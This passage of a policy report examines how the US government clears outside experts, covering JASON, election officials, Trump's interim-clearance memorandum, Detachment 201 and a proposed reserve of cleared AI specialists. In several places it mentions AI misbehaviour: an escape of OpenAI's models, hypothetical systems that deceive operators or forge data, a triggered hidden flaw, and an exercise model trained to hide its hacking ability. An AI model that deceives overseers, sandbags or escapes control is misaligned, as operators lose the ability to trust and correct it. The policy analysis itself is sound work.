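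When asked for this summary, the NNSA blacked out all of it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NNSA Fully Redacts Vital Documents on Nuclear Weapon Cores* (2026). The agency released the text on 7 August but still withheld the full report, according to Liang's *Scientists Find Plutonium Pits Are ‘Aging Slowly’* (2026).

JASON's findings only partly support the position of the Union of Concerned Scientists, which opposes the new factories and treated the findings as proof that the NNSA didn't need them. JASON also urged the agency to establish the ability to make pits, in case ageing causes problems later. The public could read both the findings and this recommendation only because of pressure from an advocacy group.

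### JASON's studies of AI

JASON published two unclassified studies of AI in 2017. It wrote the first, *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, because the Defense Department wanted to know what recent progress in AI meant for the military. JASON distinguished AI that performs particular tasks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would pursue long-term goals of its own. It saw rapid progress in task-specific AI and little in AGI. In a passage that the Federation of American Scientists quotes, JASON wrote that existing weapons with some autonomy were "not even a small step" towards machines that set their own goals.

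JASON dismissed claims that AI threatened humanity's existence as at best "uninformed", according to Motherboard's *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*.

The group was much more worried about reliability. It warned that neural networks were almost unknowably intricate and could fail in ways people had little intuition for. Engineers had no established way to check that such a system was safe, and JASON thought this could block its use in lethal weapons. It recommended that the Pentagon keep funding basic research.

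The warning about reliability has aged well, but the escape of OpenAI's models in July suggests that the confidence about AGI has not. Many AI researchers would have agreed with JASON in 2017, and security clearances could hardly have helped, since the evidence was public. But safety researchers were already arguing that capable systems might pursue unintended goals, and a group that was founded by physicists and chooses its own members may be slow to hear a minority view from another field.

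In December 2017 JASON completed a study of AI in medicine for the Department of Health and Human Services. The study looked ten years ahead and found the recent advances significant and real, according to *Hype to Reality*, an article on a health department website. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* (2018) notes that automated skin cancer detection already matched dermatologists in demonstrations.

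The Federation's list of unclassified reports, which runs to January 2022, contains no later study devoted to AI, though JASON may have done classified ones. JASON was early to study quantum computing, another threat that now worries the NSA. It reported on the subject in 1996, soon after a mathematician showed that a quantum computer could break RSA encryption.

### How the Pentagon dropped JASON in 2019

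JASON's first serious break with a sponsor was over its membership. DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, supplied nearly half of JASON's budget and told the group to admit three people it had chosen. JASON refused because the three didn't meet its standards, and DARPA ended the relationship. After about three months of uncertainty, another Pentagon office was close to a new contract with JASON, according to Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002). Finkbeiner wrote in 2011 that the group's position seemed secure.

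On 28 March 2019, days before the existing contract expired, the Pentagon cancelled the competition for its replacement. Washington Headquarters Services told MITRE in a letter, *Cancelation of Solicitation number HQ0034-19-R-0011* (2019), that the research office now needed only one study, so a contract for many made no economic sense.

That explanation left out the other agencies, which commissioned their own studies through the same contract, so ending it threatened their work too. An official who described this to the Federation of American Scientists (2019) didn't know the real reason for the cancellation, and the responsible office refused to discuss it.

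The NNSA stepped in within a month, planning a temporary contract through January 2020, according to Defense News' *Nuclear weapons agency moves to save Jason advisory group* (2019). It also commissioned studies of cybersecurity, high-altitude nuclear detection and plutonium. Members of Congress from both parties protested to the Pentagon. In December, Congress directed the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON under a different office, the Federation of American Scientists (2019) reported.

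The Pentagon still asked for no money for JASON in the 2021 budget, so the House added $3 million, according to the Federation of American Scientists (2020). MITRE, the only bidder, won a new Pentagon contract in early 2021.

That contract's ordering period ended on 27 August 2026. The Pentagon had sought possible successors in May, but no new award appears to be public. JASON seems able to continue through the winter, because a separate one-year order, worth up to $7 million, pays for its management until the end of February 2027 (HigherGov, 2026). Congress has also required the NNSA to seek an assessment from JASON by 2030 (U.S. Code, *Certification of completion of milestones with respect to plutonium pit aging*).

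### Are cleared advisers captive to their sponsors?

Critics have argued since the Vietnam War that JASON's members are less independent than they think. *Science Against the People*, a 1972 pamphlet by activist scientists in Berkeley, accused them of lending their skill and reputations to the war.

The critics had a good example in JASON's work on the Vietnam War. In 1966 one JASON study examined the bombing of North Vietnam, and another proposed an electronic barrier of sensors and mines to stop supplies moving south. Both studies influenced Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, according to the Nautilus Institute. Members had hoped the barrier would replace the bombing, but the military built a version of it and used the sensors to find more targets to bomb.

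Members could reply that staying in the group let them argue against something worse. Around the same time, one of them heard a senior officer suggest that it might be good to "toss in a nuke from time to time", according to POGO's *JASON and the Bureaucrats*. Several members then wrote a secret study concluding that using nuclear weapons in Vietnam would harm the United States. Nobody knows whether the government would have used them without the study.

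Knowing secrets can also change how an adviser thinks. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, recalled in his memoir *Secrets* (2002) that he warned Henry Kissinger about this in 1968. He said a newly cleared official soon stops learning from anyone without the same clearances, because he keeps wondering what they would think if they knew what he knows. JASON's members probably suffer less from this than full-time officials, since they spend most of the year among uncleared colleagues who are willing to contradict them.

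Members emphasize their independence above all. They have other jobs and choose their own colleagues, and in 2002 they gave up nearly half their budget to keep the right to choose them. Sponsors told Finkbeiner that the members were often arrogant and naive, but also objective. These points are good answers to the charge that JASON tells sponsors what they want to hear.

They don't address which questions JASON is asked. JASON can tell the NNSA how plutonium ages, but since it stays out of policy, it won't tell the agency whether the country needs new warheads. An agency can usually avoid asking a question if it fears the answer. Outsiders also can't count how often JASON has disappointed a sponsor, because most reports are secret and the group doesn't formally track what happens to them.

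### What an AI panel could copy

Like JASON, an AI panel could clear people before it needs them, and officials would get to know someone like Ruth over several summers. Letting members choose their colleagues would make it harder for a White House to remove someone like Burns for having worked at a company it disliked, though it could still deny him access or cut off the panel's funding.

JASON's practice of choosing its own members has drawbacks. Only about 10 per cent of members were women in 2011, and JASON didn't begin adding biologists until the 1990s. A panel of eminent professors might overlook a young independent researcher with no doctorate, much as federal hiring teams do.

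JASON had many sponsors in 2019, but they all depended on one contract, which one Pentagon office could end. An AI panel, or the proposed reserve of cleared AI experts, would be safer if at least two agencies could each keep it running alone.

Citizenship is a harder problem, because Anjali, the invented Indian researcher, couldn't join a panel whose members all need Top Secret clearances. A panel could let foreign members work on its unclassified questions, but they would miss the discussions that the members Finkbeiner interviewed valued most.

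Shareholdings would also create conflicts of interest. A physicist who studies plutonium is unlikely to own shares in a company that makes plutonium pits, but people who have worked at AI companies often own shares in them. Hiring them through a contractor such as MITRE would avoid most of the legal problem, but it wouldn't persuade Google to show its unreleased model to a panel member who owns Anthropic shares.

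JASON's usual pace suits research on plutonium better than research on AI. Congress ordered its latest study of plutonium ageing in 2024, and JASON finished it in March 2026. In roughly that time, Anthropic went from Claude 3 Sonnet to Opus 4.6. The government's 30 days with a new model could easily fall between two of JASON's summer studies.

JASON can work faster when it chooses to. It meets at least four times a year and sometimes writes short letter reports. In 2020, on its own initiative, it studied how universities could reopen their laboratories during the pandemic, and it had published and updated its advice by late August. A small AI team on call all year could probably answer a narrow question within 30 days if its members' universities released them at short notice.

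An AI panel would also need access to the evidence, and it would have to ask AI companies for much of it. In 1995 the government could show JASON everything relevant because it owned both the weapons and the records of past tests.

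## Three attempts to clear outsiders quickly

JASON's members get their clearances long before an agency needs their advice, but the American government has also tried to bring outsiders in quickly. After Russian hackers probed election systems in 2016, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set out to clear the officials who run elections in the states. On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered immediate Top Secret/SCI clearances for new White House staff. That June the Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels, including one current and one former OpenAI executive. All three efforts had powerful backers, which most applicants lack, so they are a fair test of how much backing can shorten the wait.

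### Election officials and the Russian hackers

States run American elections, even presidential ones, and the federal government mostly offers help. In 2016 federal agencies had the intelligence about threats to the states' voting systems. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the FBI sent states a technical alert on 18 August, and a second warning in October listed suspicious internet addresses, but nobody told the states that a foreign government was behind them. State IT directors saw a few more suspicious addresses among the thousands that constantly contacted their systems, and very few directors told election officials. Many of those officials learned from the press or a Senate hearing the following summer that Russia had scanned systems in about 21 states.

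The addresses weren't secret. Federal agencies can remove the classified details from a technical warning and send the rest to anyone. But an official who gets such warnings every day needs to know why a particular one is serious, and the explanation may be classified. Clearances were supposed to let officials see that explanation.

Jeh Johnson, President Obama's Homeland Security Secretary, declared election systems part of the nation's critical infrastructure on 6 January 2017. He also required his department to clear election officials where appropriate. In June, Connie Lawson, who oversaw Indiana's elections as its secretary of state, told senators that none of her counterparts in other states was yet authorised to receive classified threat information (The Intercept, 2017). By March 2018, more than fourteen months after Johnson's declaration, about 20 officials had full clearances, as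 Kirstjen Nielsen, by then Homeland Security Secretary, admitted to the Senate Intelligence Committee (*Open Hearing*, 2018). Her department was aiming to clear up to three in each state, or 150 in total.

Clearances then came faster. The department's inspector general reported in *Progress Made, But Additional Efforts Are Needed to Secure the Election Infrastructure* (2019) that 87 of the 100 eligible officials had clearances in July 2018, 43 of them full and 44 interim. The Senate committee put the total at 92 in August, the latest available count before the vote on 6 November, but didn't separate full clearances from interim ones. The inspector general doesn't explain why only 100 officials were eligible when the goal was 150, though some states may have put forward fewer than three names.

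The 43 full clearances took four months on average and nine at most. That average is shorter than the 197 days a contractor now waits for a Secret clearance, but it excludes the 44 people whose cases were still open. One federal election official told the inspector general that his clearance had taken more than a year.

Interim clearances came sooner. In October 2017 officials told CyberScoop that DHS could issue one within 30 days when necessary. The inspector general put the wait in the 44 interim cases at about two months. Virginia and New Jersey held elections that autumn, and some of their officials were still waiting for clearances 31 days beforehand.

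State officials had to meet the same standards as federal employees, and DHS couldn't speed up the investigations itself because another agency ran them. Nielsen said that DHS had put election officials ahead of applicants from other industries. But the office that handled their paperwork had only four people for the job, and the same four processed requests for about 5,000 state, local and tribal personnel. Officials discussed moving the work to another office by November 2018, which would have been too late for that month's election.

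### One day of access to secrets

Because clearances were taking so long, DHS used read-ins to brief people without them. A read-in permits someone to hear particular classified information on a particular occasion. The intelligence director's office, DHS and the FBI hosted a classified briefing on 16 February 2018, when the state officials were already in Washington for a conference, according to the Maine Secretary of State's *Secretary Dunlap attends classified DHS briefing on security of elections* (2018). The intelligence director's office told CyberScoop that the participants had received a "one-time limited read-in" and that this didn't mean they all had clearances.

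Nielsen told senators the following month that DHS would no longer let clearances delay it, and that if it had something to share, it would read in the right state officials that day. The arrangement covered every state, though it is not clear exactly when. The Senate committee's report says that by late 2017 all state election officials had received either an interim Secret clearance or a one-day read-in, but it cites evidence from the March 2018 hearing, which came after the February briefing.

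A read-in may take a day, but the February briefing came 406 days after Johnson's declaration. Nielsen testified in March that DHS had worked out a read-in procedure with other agencies and now knew whom to contact in every state, which it hadn't known in 2016.

Nobody had finished checking the guests, but the security risk was fairly small. The briefings were at Secret level and the hosts decided what to reveal, so an untrustworthy guest could have leaked only what he heard in the room. Withholding the warnings was dangerous too, because the guests were the people under attack.

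The more serious complaint was that officials learned little from the briefings. Kim Wyman, Washington state's secretary of state, said in Route Fifty's *State Officials Want More Election Security Intel From Feds* (2018) that the briefing mostly confirmed what she already knew. The day after the briefing, New Hampshire's secretary of state was still asking how certain DHS was that Russia had carried out the one confirmed breach of 2016, in Illinois. Other officials told the inspector general that a classified briefing they attended had contained nothing beyond what was in the news.

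Others got more out of the briefing. Amy Cohen, who led the association of state election directors, told the Senate that it hadn't answered every question but had been "incredibly valuable". The Senate committee thought some disappointment was inevitable, because newcomers expect secret intelligence to be clear and it usually isn't. It also warned that people briefed at Secret level would probably see only limited context. Cleared officials learn to interpret intelligence over years of reading it, and a single briefing can't teach that skill.

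Officials also had trouble using what they heard. GAO's *Election Security* (2020) describes two reviews of the 2018 effort, which found that classified briefings didn't always include practical recommendations or come with an unclassified version. This made it harder for officials to tell IT staff without clearances what to fix. DHS could ask the agency that owned the information to declassify it, but state officials said this might take more than two weeks, by which time the technical details were out of date.

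An even quicker method was to ask outsiders to act without sharing the classified intelligence. In October 2018 Chris Krebs, the top cybersecurity official at DHS, said he was confident that state officials would start dealing with a threat if he asked them to, even if they weren't allowed to see the intelligence behind it (Route Fifty (2018)). An intelligence official at the time favoured a "just get it done" approach on Election Day and sorting out the consequences later.

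Krebs's method needs no clearance, but the state official has to trust the person asking. In 2016 many didn't. When Johnson first raised the critical infrastructure idea on a call with state officials that August, several feared a federal takeover of elections. Later, officials in one state decided that the DHS staff assigned to them knew nothing about the state, and the staff admitted to reading from a spreadsheet. In spring 2018 state and local officials still told the inspector general that lack of trust was the main obstacle to asking for help. By early 2020, officials in five of the eight states GAO contacted reported that relations had improved markedly since 2017. On this evidence, building trust took two or three years, compared with four months for an average clearance.

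Much of the useful help never involved classified information. By October 2018, 35 states had signed up for remote scans for weaknesses in their systems, and DHS could start one within about a week. An unclassified alert service had members in all 50 states.

Congress later made sponsorship routine for each state's chief election official. A December 2019 law, codified in the U.S. Code as *Assessment of foreign intelligence threats to Federal elections*, requires the Director of National Intelligence to support DHS in sponsoring that official for a clearance, up to Top Secret, when they take office. The director may also grant interim clearances to the official and one deputy. Outside AI researchers, by contrast, usually have to find their own sponsors.

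The law can't make the agencies keep sharing information. In the Office of Senator Warner's *Letter to ODNI DOJ FBI DHS and NSA re Election Security Briefings* (2026), sent in June, Senators Warner and Padilla complained that the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had not met requests for briefings on the midterm elections, though they had met such requests in previous years. They also wrote that nobody had taken meaningful steps to coordinate information sharing. Both are Democrats writing to a Republican administration, and the briefings they requested were for senators, but state officials are probably not hearing much more.

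### Trump's memorandum for White House staff

President Trump's order of January 2025 was much simpler. The Federal Register's *Memorandum To Resolve the Backlog of Security Clearances* (2025) has four instructions:

- The White House Counsel, the President's official lawyer, gives the White House security office a list of people, who immediately receive interim Top Secret/SCI clearances for up to six months.
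- Those people immediately get access to the buildings and technology their jobs require.
- The Counsel can add names as necessary.
- The Counsel can revoke anyone's interim clearance as necessary.

The memorandum requires no check before a name goes on the list, not even fingerprints or a credit report. It doesn't forbid checks either, so the Counsel or the security office may have made some. The Counsel, a lawyer who works for the President, decides who goes on the list, and the memorandum states no criteria.

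The six-month limit is loose because the memorandum sets no date after which the Counsel must stop adding names. Six months from 20 January ended on 20 July, but someone he listed on 1 June could apparently have kept the clearance until 1 December. The memorandum also does not rule out listing the same person twice.

Trump blamed the delays on a backlog created by the Biden administration. According to a CNN story carried by ABC 17 News, the FBI did have hundreds of applications waiting, partly because Trump's transition team had waited about a month after the election to sign the agreements the FBI needed before it could start. If the team had signed promptly, the new administration might have needed fewer exceptions.

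The case for the order is that a President has to govern from his first day. Staff without clearances couldn't enter the White House complex or use its systems, according to the memorandum, so they couldn't do their jobs. The President also has very wide constitutional authority over classified information. If he can tell an adviser a secret himself, it may seem pedantic to make the adviser wait months to read it.

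National security lawyers inside and outside the government called the step unusual, if not unprecedented, according to Perez, Cohen and Lillis of CNN. A former official told them that skipping the process was dangerous and "stupid". In *Presidential Action on Security Clearance for White House Employees*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Orpett (2025) stressed that the order gave people the highest level of clearance without full investigations.

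The objection is strong because Top Secret/SCI material includes the intelligence agencies' sources, and a person whose clearance is revoked still knows what she has read. Suppose the Counsel listed 100 people who resembled ordinary contractors. Since about 98 per cent of contractor cases end favourably, about two of the 100 would not have passed the usual vetting but would have had access to this material for up to six months. The real number could be higher or lower, because political appointees aren't ordinary contractors and the memorandum doesn't give the length of the list.

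The memorandum drew particular attention because of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk led. Trump established DOGE within the Executive Office of the President on the same day, so the Counsel could have listed the people it hired there. The memorandum was less clearly useful to DOGE staff on other agencies' payrolls, because it concerns people hired to work in the Executive Office.

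Within two weeks, DOGE staff clashed with two security chiefs at the US Agency for International Development, which ran American foreign aid. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that the chiefs had refused to let the staff see classified material because the staff's clearances weren't high enough. The administration put both chiefs on leave, and the DOGE staff got in. A DOGE spokeswoman said nobody had seen classified material without a proper clearance. Both accounts could be true if some of the staff had interim clearances that the chiefs didn't know about or wouldn't accept, but that is a guess. Most of the court cases about DOGE's access concerned personal records, such as Social Security data, so they are a poor guide to how the Counsel used his list.

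### Executives in uniform

Detachment 201, also called the Executive Innovation Corps, is a unit of the Army Reserve for senior people from technology companies. The Army planned to swear in the first four on 13 June 2025, according to U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025):

- Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of Palantir, a software company and defence contractor
- Andrew Bosworth, chief technology officer of Meta
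- Kevin Weil, then chief product officer of OpenAI
- Bob McGrew, a former chief research officer of OpenAI who was advising Thinking Machines Lab, another AI company

They became lieutenant colonels, a rank that career officers usually reach after more than fifteen years, and would serve part-time as senior advisers.

In its launch statement, the Army promised "targeted projects", but that month it hadn't identified which ones, according to Defense One's *The Army’s not sure what its new ‘Executive Innovation Corps’ will actually do* (2025). The four were due to finish a course for newly commissioned officers at Fort Benning in July. When asked what they would work on, an Army official told Defense One (2025), "There isn't an answer yet." There was also little detail on how they should conduct themselves while representing the Army.

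A commission does not itself grant a clearance, but Army officers generally have to qualify for a Secret clearance, so the four presumably went through at least that much vetting. Sankar may well have already held a higher clearance, given his company's work for the government. But the Army would have struggled to show that any of the four needed to see a particular file while it couldn't name a project.

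The executives may not have needed classified information at first. The Army's chief spokesman told Breaking Defense (2025) that the unit would help with "broader conceptual things", such as how to attract technical people to the military and train them.

Conflicts of interest are a bigger worry here than espionage. Sankar advises an army that his company wants as a customer. If he helps to choose a type of software, he could favour Palantir without meaning to, because he thinks its approach is right. The criminal ban on federal employees taking part in matters that affect their own finances presumably covers reservists while they are on duty. But the ban applies to specific matters, so it might not cover general advice about what the Army should spend money on.

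The Army can reply that it has no other way to get such people. None of the four was likely to give up his career for a military salary, and as part-time reservists they didn't have to. Reservists are also subject to military law while they serve, which gives the Army more control over them than over a consultant.

The arrangement has lasted longer than its vague start suggested. Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll commissioned a second group on 10 June 2026, at a public ceremony with historical re-enactments, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). The members' political acceptance is therefore very visible. The unit takes people at "executive or C-suite level", so Ruth, the invented safety researcher with a clean record and no sponsor, wouldn't qualify, however much she knew about deceptive models.

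### Where the speed came from

| | Election officials | White House staff | Detachment 201 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it | Homeland Security Secretary | President, through the White House Counsel | US Army |
| How many people | 92 cleared by August 2018, some only on an interim basis | Everyone on the Counsel's list; no number set | Four in the first group |
| Time taken | Four months on average for a full clearance, one or two for an interim one, a day for a read-in | None, once the Counsel listed a name | Commissioned in June 2025, with no assignments by July |
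| What they got | Secret-level information, for some only at a single briefing | Interim Top Secret/SCI for up to six months | A rank and an advisory role, with any clearance a separate decision |
| Main problem | Slow start and thin briefings | No check required before access | No defined work, and possible conflicts of interest |

Faster checking contributed very little to the time saved. The closest example was the priority election officials received, which moved them up the queue without changing what investigators looked at. Giving priority is the safest way to save time. It barely delays other applicants when 100 people receive it, but would delay them substantially if 10,000 did.

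The government saved more time by accepting risk, and the amount of risk it accepted varied widely. For the one-day read-ins, it let people hear secrets before it had finished vetting them, but kept the information at Secret level and chose every item they heard. An interim clearance gave the holder months of access, but only after some early checks. The 2025 memorandum allowed six months of access at the highest level and required no checks. Its safeguards were the Counsel's judgement of the people he listed and his power to revoke their clearances.

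A senior official's order mattered in all three cases, but it worked quickly only where the official controlled every step. Trump could order the clearances, and a security office in his own building could carry out the order. Johnson could declare that election officials should have clearances, but he left office two weeks later, and his department depended on outside investigators, intelligence it didn't own and states that distrusted it. General Groves was closer to Trump's position when he ordered Oppenheimer's clearance in 1943, because both the secrets and the security officers belonged to his project.

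The kind of access matters as much as the speed. A read-in suits someone who has to act on a warning, for example by taking a voter database offline. It would be much less useful to Ruth if the Pentagon asked her to find out why a classified AI system was deceiving its operators. She would need to study the logs, form a theory, test it and return to the logs, probably for weeks. She might learn in a one-day briefing that the model had forged some satellite data, but be unable to examine how. She would need at least an interim clearance that covered the system, and a senior official willing to take responsibility for giving it to her.

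Access that depends on one official's favour can also disappear quickly. On the day he ordered the interim clearances, Trump revoked the clearances of about 50 people who had signed a letter suggesting that a story about Hunter Biden's laptop might be a Russian operation. A commentary in Defense One (2025) said he had stripped clearances from people he disliked and created a temporary way around the process for people he liked. People on the Counsel's list have no better protection, because the memorandum creates no enforceable right and the Counsel can remove a name without giving a reason.

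## The proposal for a reserve of cleared AI experts

The Department of Homeland Security started clearing election officials only after Russian hackers had probed their systems, and some officials were still waiting when the next elections arrived. A reserve of AI experts would avoid this problem by vetting people before a crisis. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, by O'Brien, Williams and colleagues, proposed such a reserve in November 2025. LawAI's findings on federal hiring come from the same report, which LawAI staff wrote with Cambridge ERA and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which first published it.

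LawAI thinks an AI crisis could plausibly hit the United States within two to five years. For example, someone might remotely trigger a hidden flaw in an AI system that runs part of the country's infrastructure. Permanently hiring hundreds of specialists to prepare for this would be very expensive if the government matched industry salaries. The specialists' knowledge would also soon go out of date, and nobody knows which specialists a crisis will require.

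### How members would join and serve

The reserve would draw citizens from companies, universities and nonprofits. LawAI lists eight kinds of expertise that a crisis might call for, including testing models, tracing corrupted data and working on AI hardware.

An agency would recruit these people, pay for their clearances and keep them in what LawAI calls "zero-hour" status. They would be on the agency's books but work no hours for it, and would keep their ordinary jobs. In a crisis, the agency could call them in without waiting for vetting. The reserve would give Ruth, the invented safety researcher with a clean record, the sponsor she lacks.

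To sponsor a reservist, an agency would have to justify her need for a clearance before anyone knows what classified information she will use. LawAI argues that crises are too unpredictable for agencies to wait until they know.

Once called, members would serve as special government employees, the legal category for short-term staff subject to the lighter ethics rules and the 130-day limit. Their usual employers could keep paying them, which matters because LawAI proposes paying them roughly as the military pays its reservists, and that is less than most AI engineers earn.

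LawAI also wants members to have job protection like that of military reservists, whose employers must generally take them back after they serve. A presidential memorandum can't impose this on private companies, so Congress would probably have to pass a law. Congress did this in 2022 for reservists who work for the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) after disasters.

Members would train together regularly. New federal staff usually wait a few weeks for badges, computers and accounts, so the reserve should issue these during training. Otherwise, an expert with a valid clearance could still be waiting for computer access during much of the 30 days the government has with a new model.

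LawAI suggests four possible hosts: the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NIST. The White House is closest to the decisions, but a reserve there would be the most vulnerable to changes in staff and political mood. NIST already houses the AI testing centre, whose advice the White House apparently ignored this summer. Homeland Security has experience with emergencies, but its clearance office was badly overstretched in 2018. The Energy Department looks like the best choice because it grants its own clearances and its laboratories already have secure rooms.

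### The cost of clearing 200 experts

LawAI reports that processing a person's first Top Secret clearance costs an agency more than $5,000, so clearing 200 experts would cost at least $1 million. This assumes that all 200 need new clearances, that no case needs extra investigation or priority handling, and that the agency pays in full for people who later fail or withdraw.

The number who drop out is hard to predict. Only about 2 per cent of contractors' cases end unfavourably, but the rate for AI researchers could be much higher because of drug use, foreign ties or second thoughts about prepublication review.

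| Fail or withdraw | Cleared out of 200 | Cost per cleared expert | Applicants needed to clear 200 | Cost of clearing 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 196 | $5,102 | 205 | $1,025,000 |
| 10% | 180 | $5,556 | 223 | $1,115,000 |
| 25% | 150 | $6,667 | 267 | $1,335,000 |
| 40% | 120 | $8,333 | 334 | $1,670,000 |

Even if two in five dropped out, clearing 200 people would cost only about a ninth of the AI testing centre's funding for 2026.

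Time is a bigger problem than money. At the contractor average of 243 days, a typical member would get her clearance around 4 September 2027, and some would wait much longer. If a quarter of members dropped out and the agency started clearing replacements only then, the replacements would be ready around 4 May 2028. Putting 67 extra people forward at the start would cost $335,000 and avoid most of that second wait.

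The sum does not cover most of what a working reserve would need. Members who handle intelligence would need SCI approval, perhaps a polygraph, and a secure room to read in. If the agency began work on a room in January 2027, it might not open until 2028.

Exercises could easily cost more than the vetting. Five days a year at an assumed $1,000 per person per day would add $1 million annually, excluding travel and organisers' salaries. JASON, the much smaller standing group of cleared scientists, costs roughly $9 million a year, including its studies.

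Maintaining the reserve would also cost money. If 15 per cent of members left each year, clearing 30 replacements would cost $150,000, and each place would stay empty for about eight months. If the reserve worked through a contractor, its members would also need some classified training at least every two years to keep their clearances from lapsing.

### Contracts, hiring powers and faster clearances

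LawAI makes five other recommendations but doubts that any of them would be enough alone. The closest substitute for a reserve is for an agency to sign a contract with several organisations in advance, then order work from them when it needs to. Setting up such a contract takes several months or more, but LawAI's interviewees estimated that each order would then take weeks, or two months at worst. FEMA already buys disaster supplies and services this way. The contractors' experts could also get their clearances beforehand.

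Existing contracts would help less. Some, particularly those with intelligence agencies, do let officials redirect the work if the mission changes. Alliant 2, a large government-wide contract, covers AI but seems to be aimed at modernising computer systems. A company that does this well may know little about why a model deceives its operators.

Some agencies can also use "other transactions", agreements that are exempt from many procurement rules. The government used them during the pandemic to develop vaccines. But they are mainly for research and prototypes, so an agency couldn't use one just to borrow experts. The Commerce Department, which runs the AI testing centre, also has no power to sign them.

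Contractors can advise the government but can't make its decisions or direct its employees. An agency needs its own staff who can judge the advice and come up with alternatives. Otherwise, in an AI crisis, the contractor might be the only person involved who understands the problem, and the official who has to approve her plan might be unable to tell whether it is any good.

LawAI also proposes a special power to hire AI experts during crises. Alternatively, Congress could let companies lend staff to agencies, as universities and nonprofits already do, with safeguards against undue influence. This would mainly help agencies get people from the leading AI companies. But those people would still need clearances, so a new hiring power helps most if agencies use it before a crisis.

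Faster clearances would help every group of experts. LawAI suggests paying for more investigators, checking applicants' suitability for federal employment while processing their clearances, and making more use of interim clearances. Its interviewees said an interim clearance could save several months, though some agencies restrict holders so much that they can do little useful work. More investigators would probably help less now than when LawAI wrote the report, because contractors' files now spend longer with adjudicators than with investigators. Paying for more adjudicators might help more.

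### Hiring speed at the US Tech Force

The US Tech Force is the best recent evidence of how fast the federal government can bring in technologists. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel office, launched it in December 2025 to place early-career technologists in agencies for two years. About six months later, in his June 2026 order on AI, President Trump told OPM to expand cybersecurity hiring through the Tech Force within 60 days. Only ten people had started work by then, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

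Hiring has since sped up. FedScoop's *Scott Kupor says OPM has 500 Tech Force engineers* (2026) reports that about 60 people were at work in June and about 500 on 17 November. The goal for the first group was 1,000. The programme has added nearly 90 people a month since June, a rate that could fill a reserve of 200 in less than three months, not counting the time needed for clearances.

By May, agencies had hired about 200 people but only one in twenty had started, which is more worrying for anyone planning for a crisis. The Energy Department's chief information officer blamed lengthy onboarding. Pete Waterman, who runs the government's programme for approving cloud services, wrote on LinkedIn that the preference for veterans had made hiring difficult. He was temporarily put on leave because of the post.

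The Tech Force is an imperfect comparison, because it recruits junior people for full-time jobs and it isn't clear how many of them need clearances. Reservists might be easier to recruit, since they wouldn't have to leave their employers. But vetting them could take longer, because senior researchers have more past jobs, travel and foreign colleagues to check.

### Who could come when called

Nobody knows in advance which company's model will fail. Suppose the reserve has 180 cleared members, and a quarter of them work for the company that built the failing system or own shares in it. Unless the agency grants waivers, the criminal law on conflicts of interest could bar those 45 members from working on the case.

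Agencies could prepare for this by working out, for each leading AI company, which members could serve if its model failed. LawAI also suggests "ethical walls", which keep a member away from information or decisions that would create a conflict. These might work for an engineer who traces a fault but has no say in whether the government keeps buying the product. Officials could draft waivers beforehand but not finalize them, because each depends on the facts of the case.

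Complying with the law may not satisfy the public. *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* (Stan, 2026) reported that executives from Cloudflare and the investment firm Sutter Hill joined the Army's part-time unit for technology executives in June, and that ethics watchdogs demanded answers about conflicts of interest.

LawAI warns that employers may resist lending people in a crisis, when those people are most valuable to them. Job protection would stop a company from firing a reservist, but a manager could still discourage her from joining or urge her to stay when she is called up. The manager might be right to want her to stay. If the company's own model is attacking computer networks, its engineers can probably do more good at the company than in government. A small nonprofit could lose half of its research team in a single call-up. The reserve should therefore avoid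 taking too many people from one team, and each employer should agree beforehand whom it would release.

Most non-citizens couldn't join, however well they knew the failing system. LawAI calls the subject ripe for future research. The reserve could still have an uncleared branch for people like Anjali, the hypothetical Indian researcher, and that branch would require almost no vetting.

### Would officials listen?

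A reservist could arrive on the first day of a crisis with a valid clearance but not know anyone in the building. LawAI proposes joint exercises mainly so that people can work together smoothly, but officials could also learn from the exercises whose advice to trust.

For that purpose, the exercises should have a right answer. The organisers could secretly train a model to hide its hacking ability and give it to a dozen reservists for a week. An official would then decide, on their advice alone, whether to disconnect the model. Afterwards everyone would learn who had been right and how confident each person had been. Real warnings rarely provide such a clear test, because officials who act on a warning may never find out whether the disaster would have happened.

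The exercises work only if the officials who would handle a real crisis attend, but senior officials are busy and often change jobs. A reserve of 200 covers more kinds of expertise than a small panel, but no official will get to know 200 people through a few exercises a year. She would probably call the ten or twenty she remembered, and the rest would depend on those people's recommendations.

Exercises can't protect members from politics either. The White House could strike a reservist off the list for having worked at Anthropic, much as it reportedly had Collin Burns removed from the AI testing centre.

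### What the government has adopted

President Trump adopted the basic idea seven months after the report came out. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, orders OPM to "initiate efforts to establish" an AI National Security Strategic Reserve of experts from outside government. OPM had 120 days, until 3 October, to begin, and planning alone could have met that deadline. It doesn't appear to have announced any members, budget or start date.

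The one-sentence order for the reserve doesn't mention clearances, pay, training or job protection. It puts OPM in charge, coordinating with Homeland Security. OPM knows how to hire people but has little obvious need for classified advice on AI, so another agency would probably have to provide the work that justifies the clearances.

Two advocacy groups have suggested firmer versions. In March, Mahmood (2026) published *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* with the America First Policy Institute, a think tank friendly to Trump. The brief called for a part-time Tech Force Reserve whose members could keep their private-sector careers, and for a new power to hire highly qualified AI experts. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's Military Is Racing to Integrate AI. Does It Have the Talent?* is closer to LawAI's plan. It argues that the President's reserve lacks the funding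 and legal basis to outlast his administration, and asks Congress to write a reserve of cleared AI experts into the annual defence bill.

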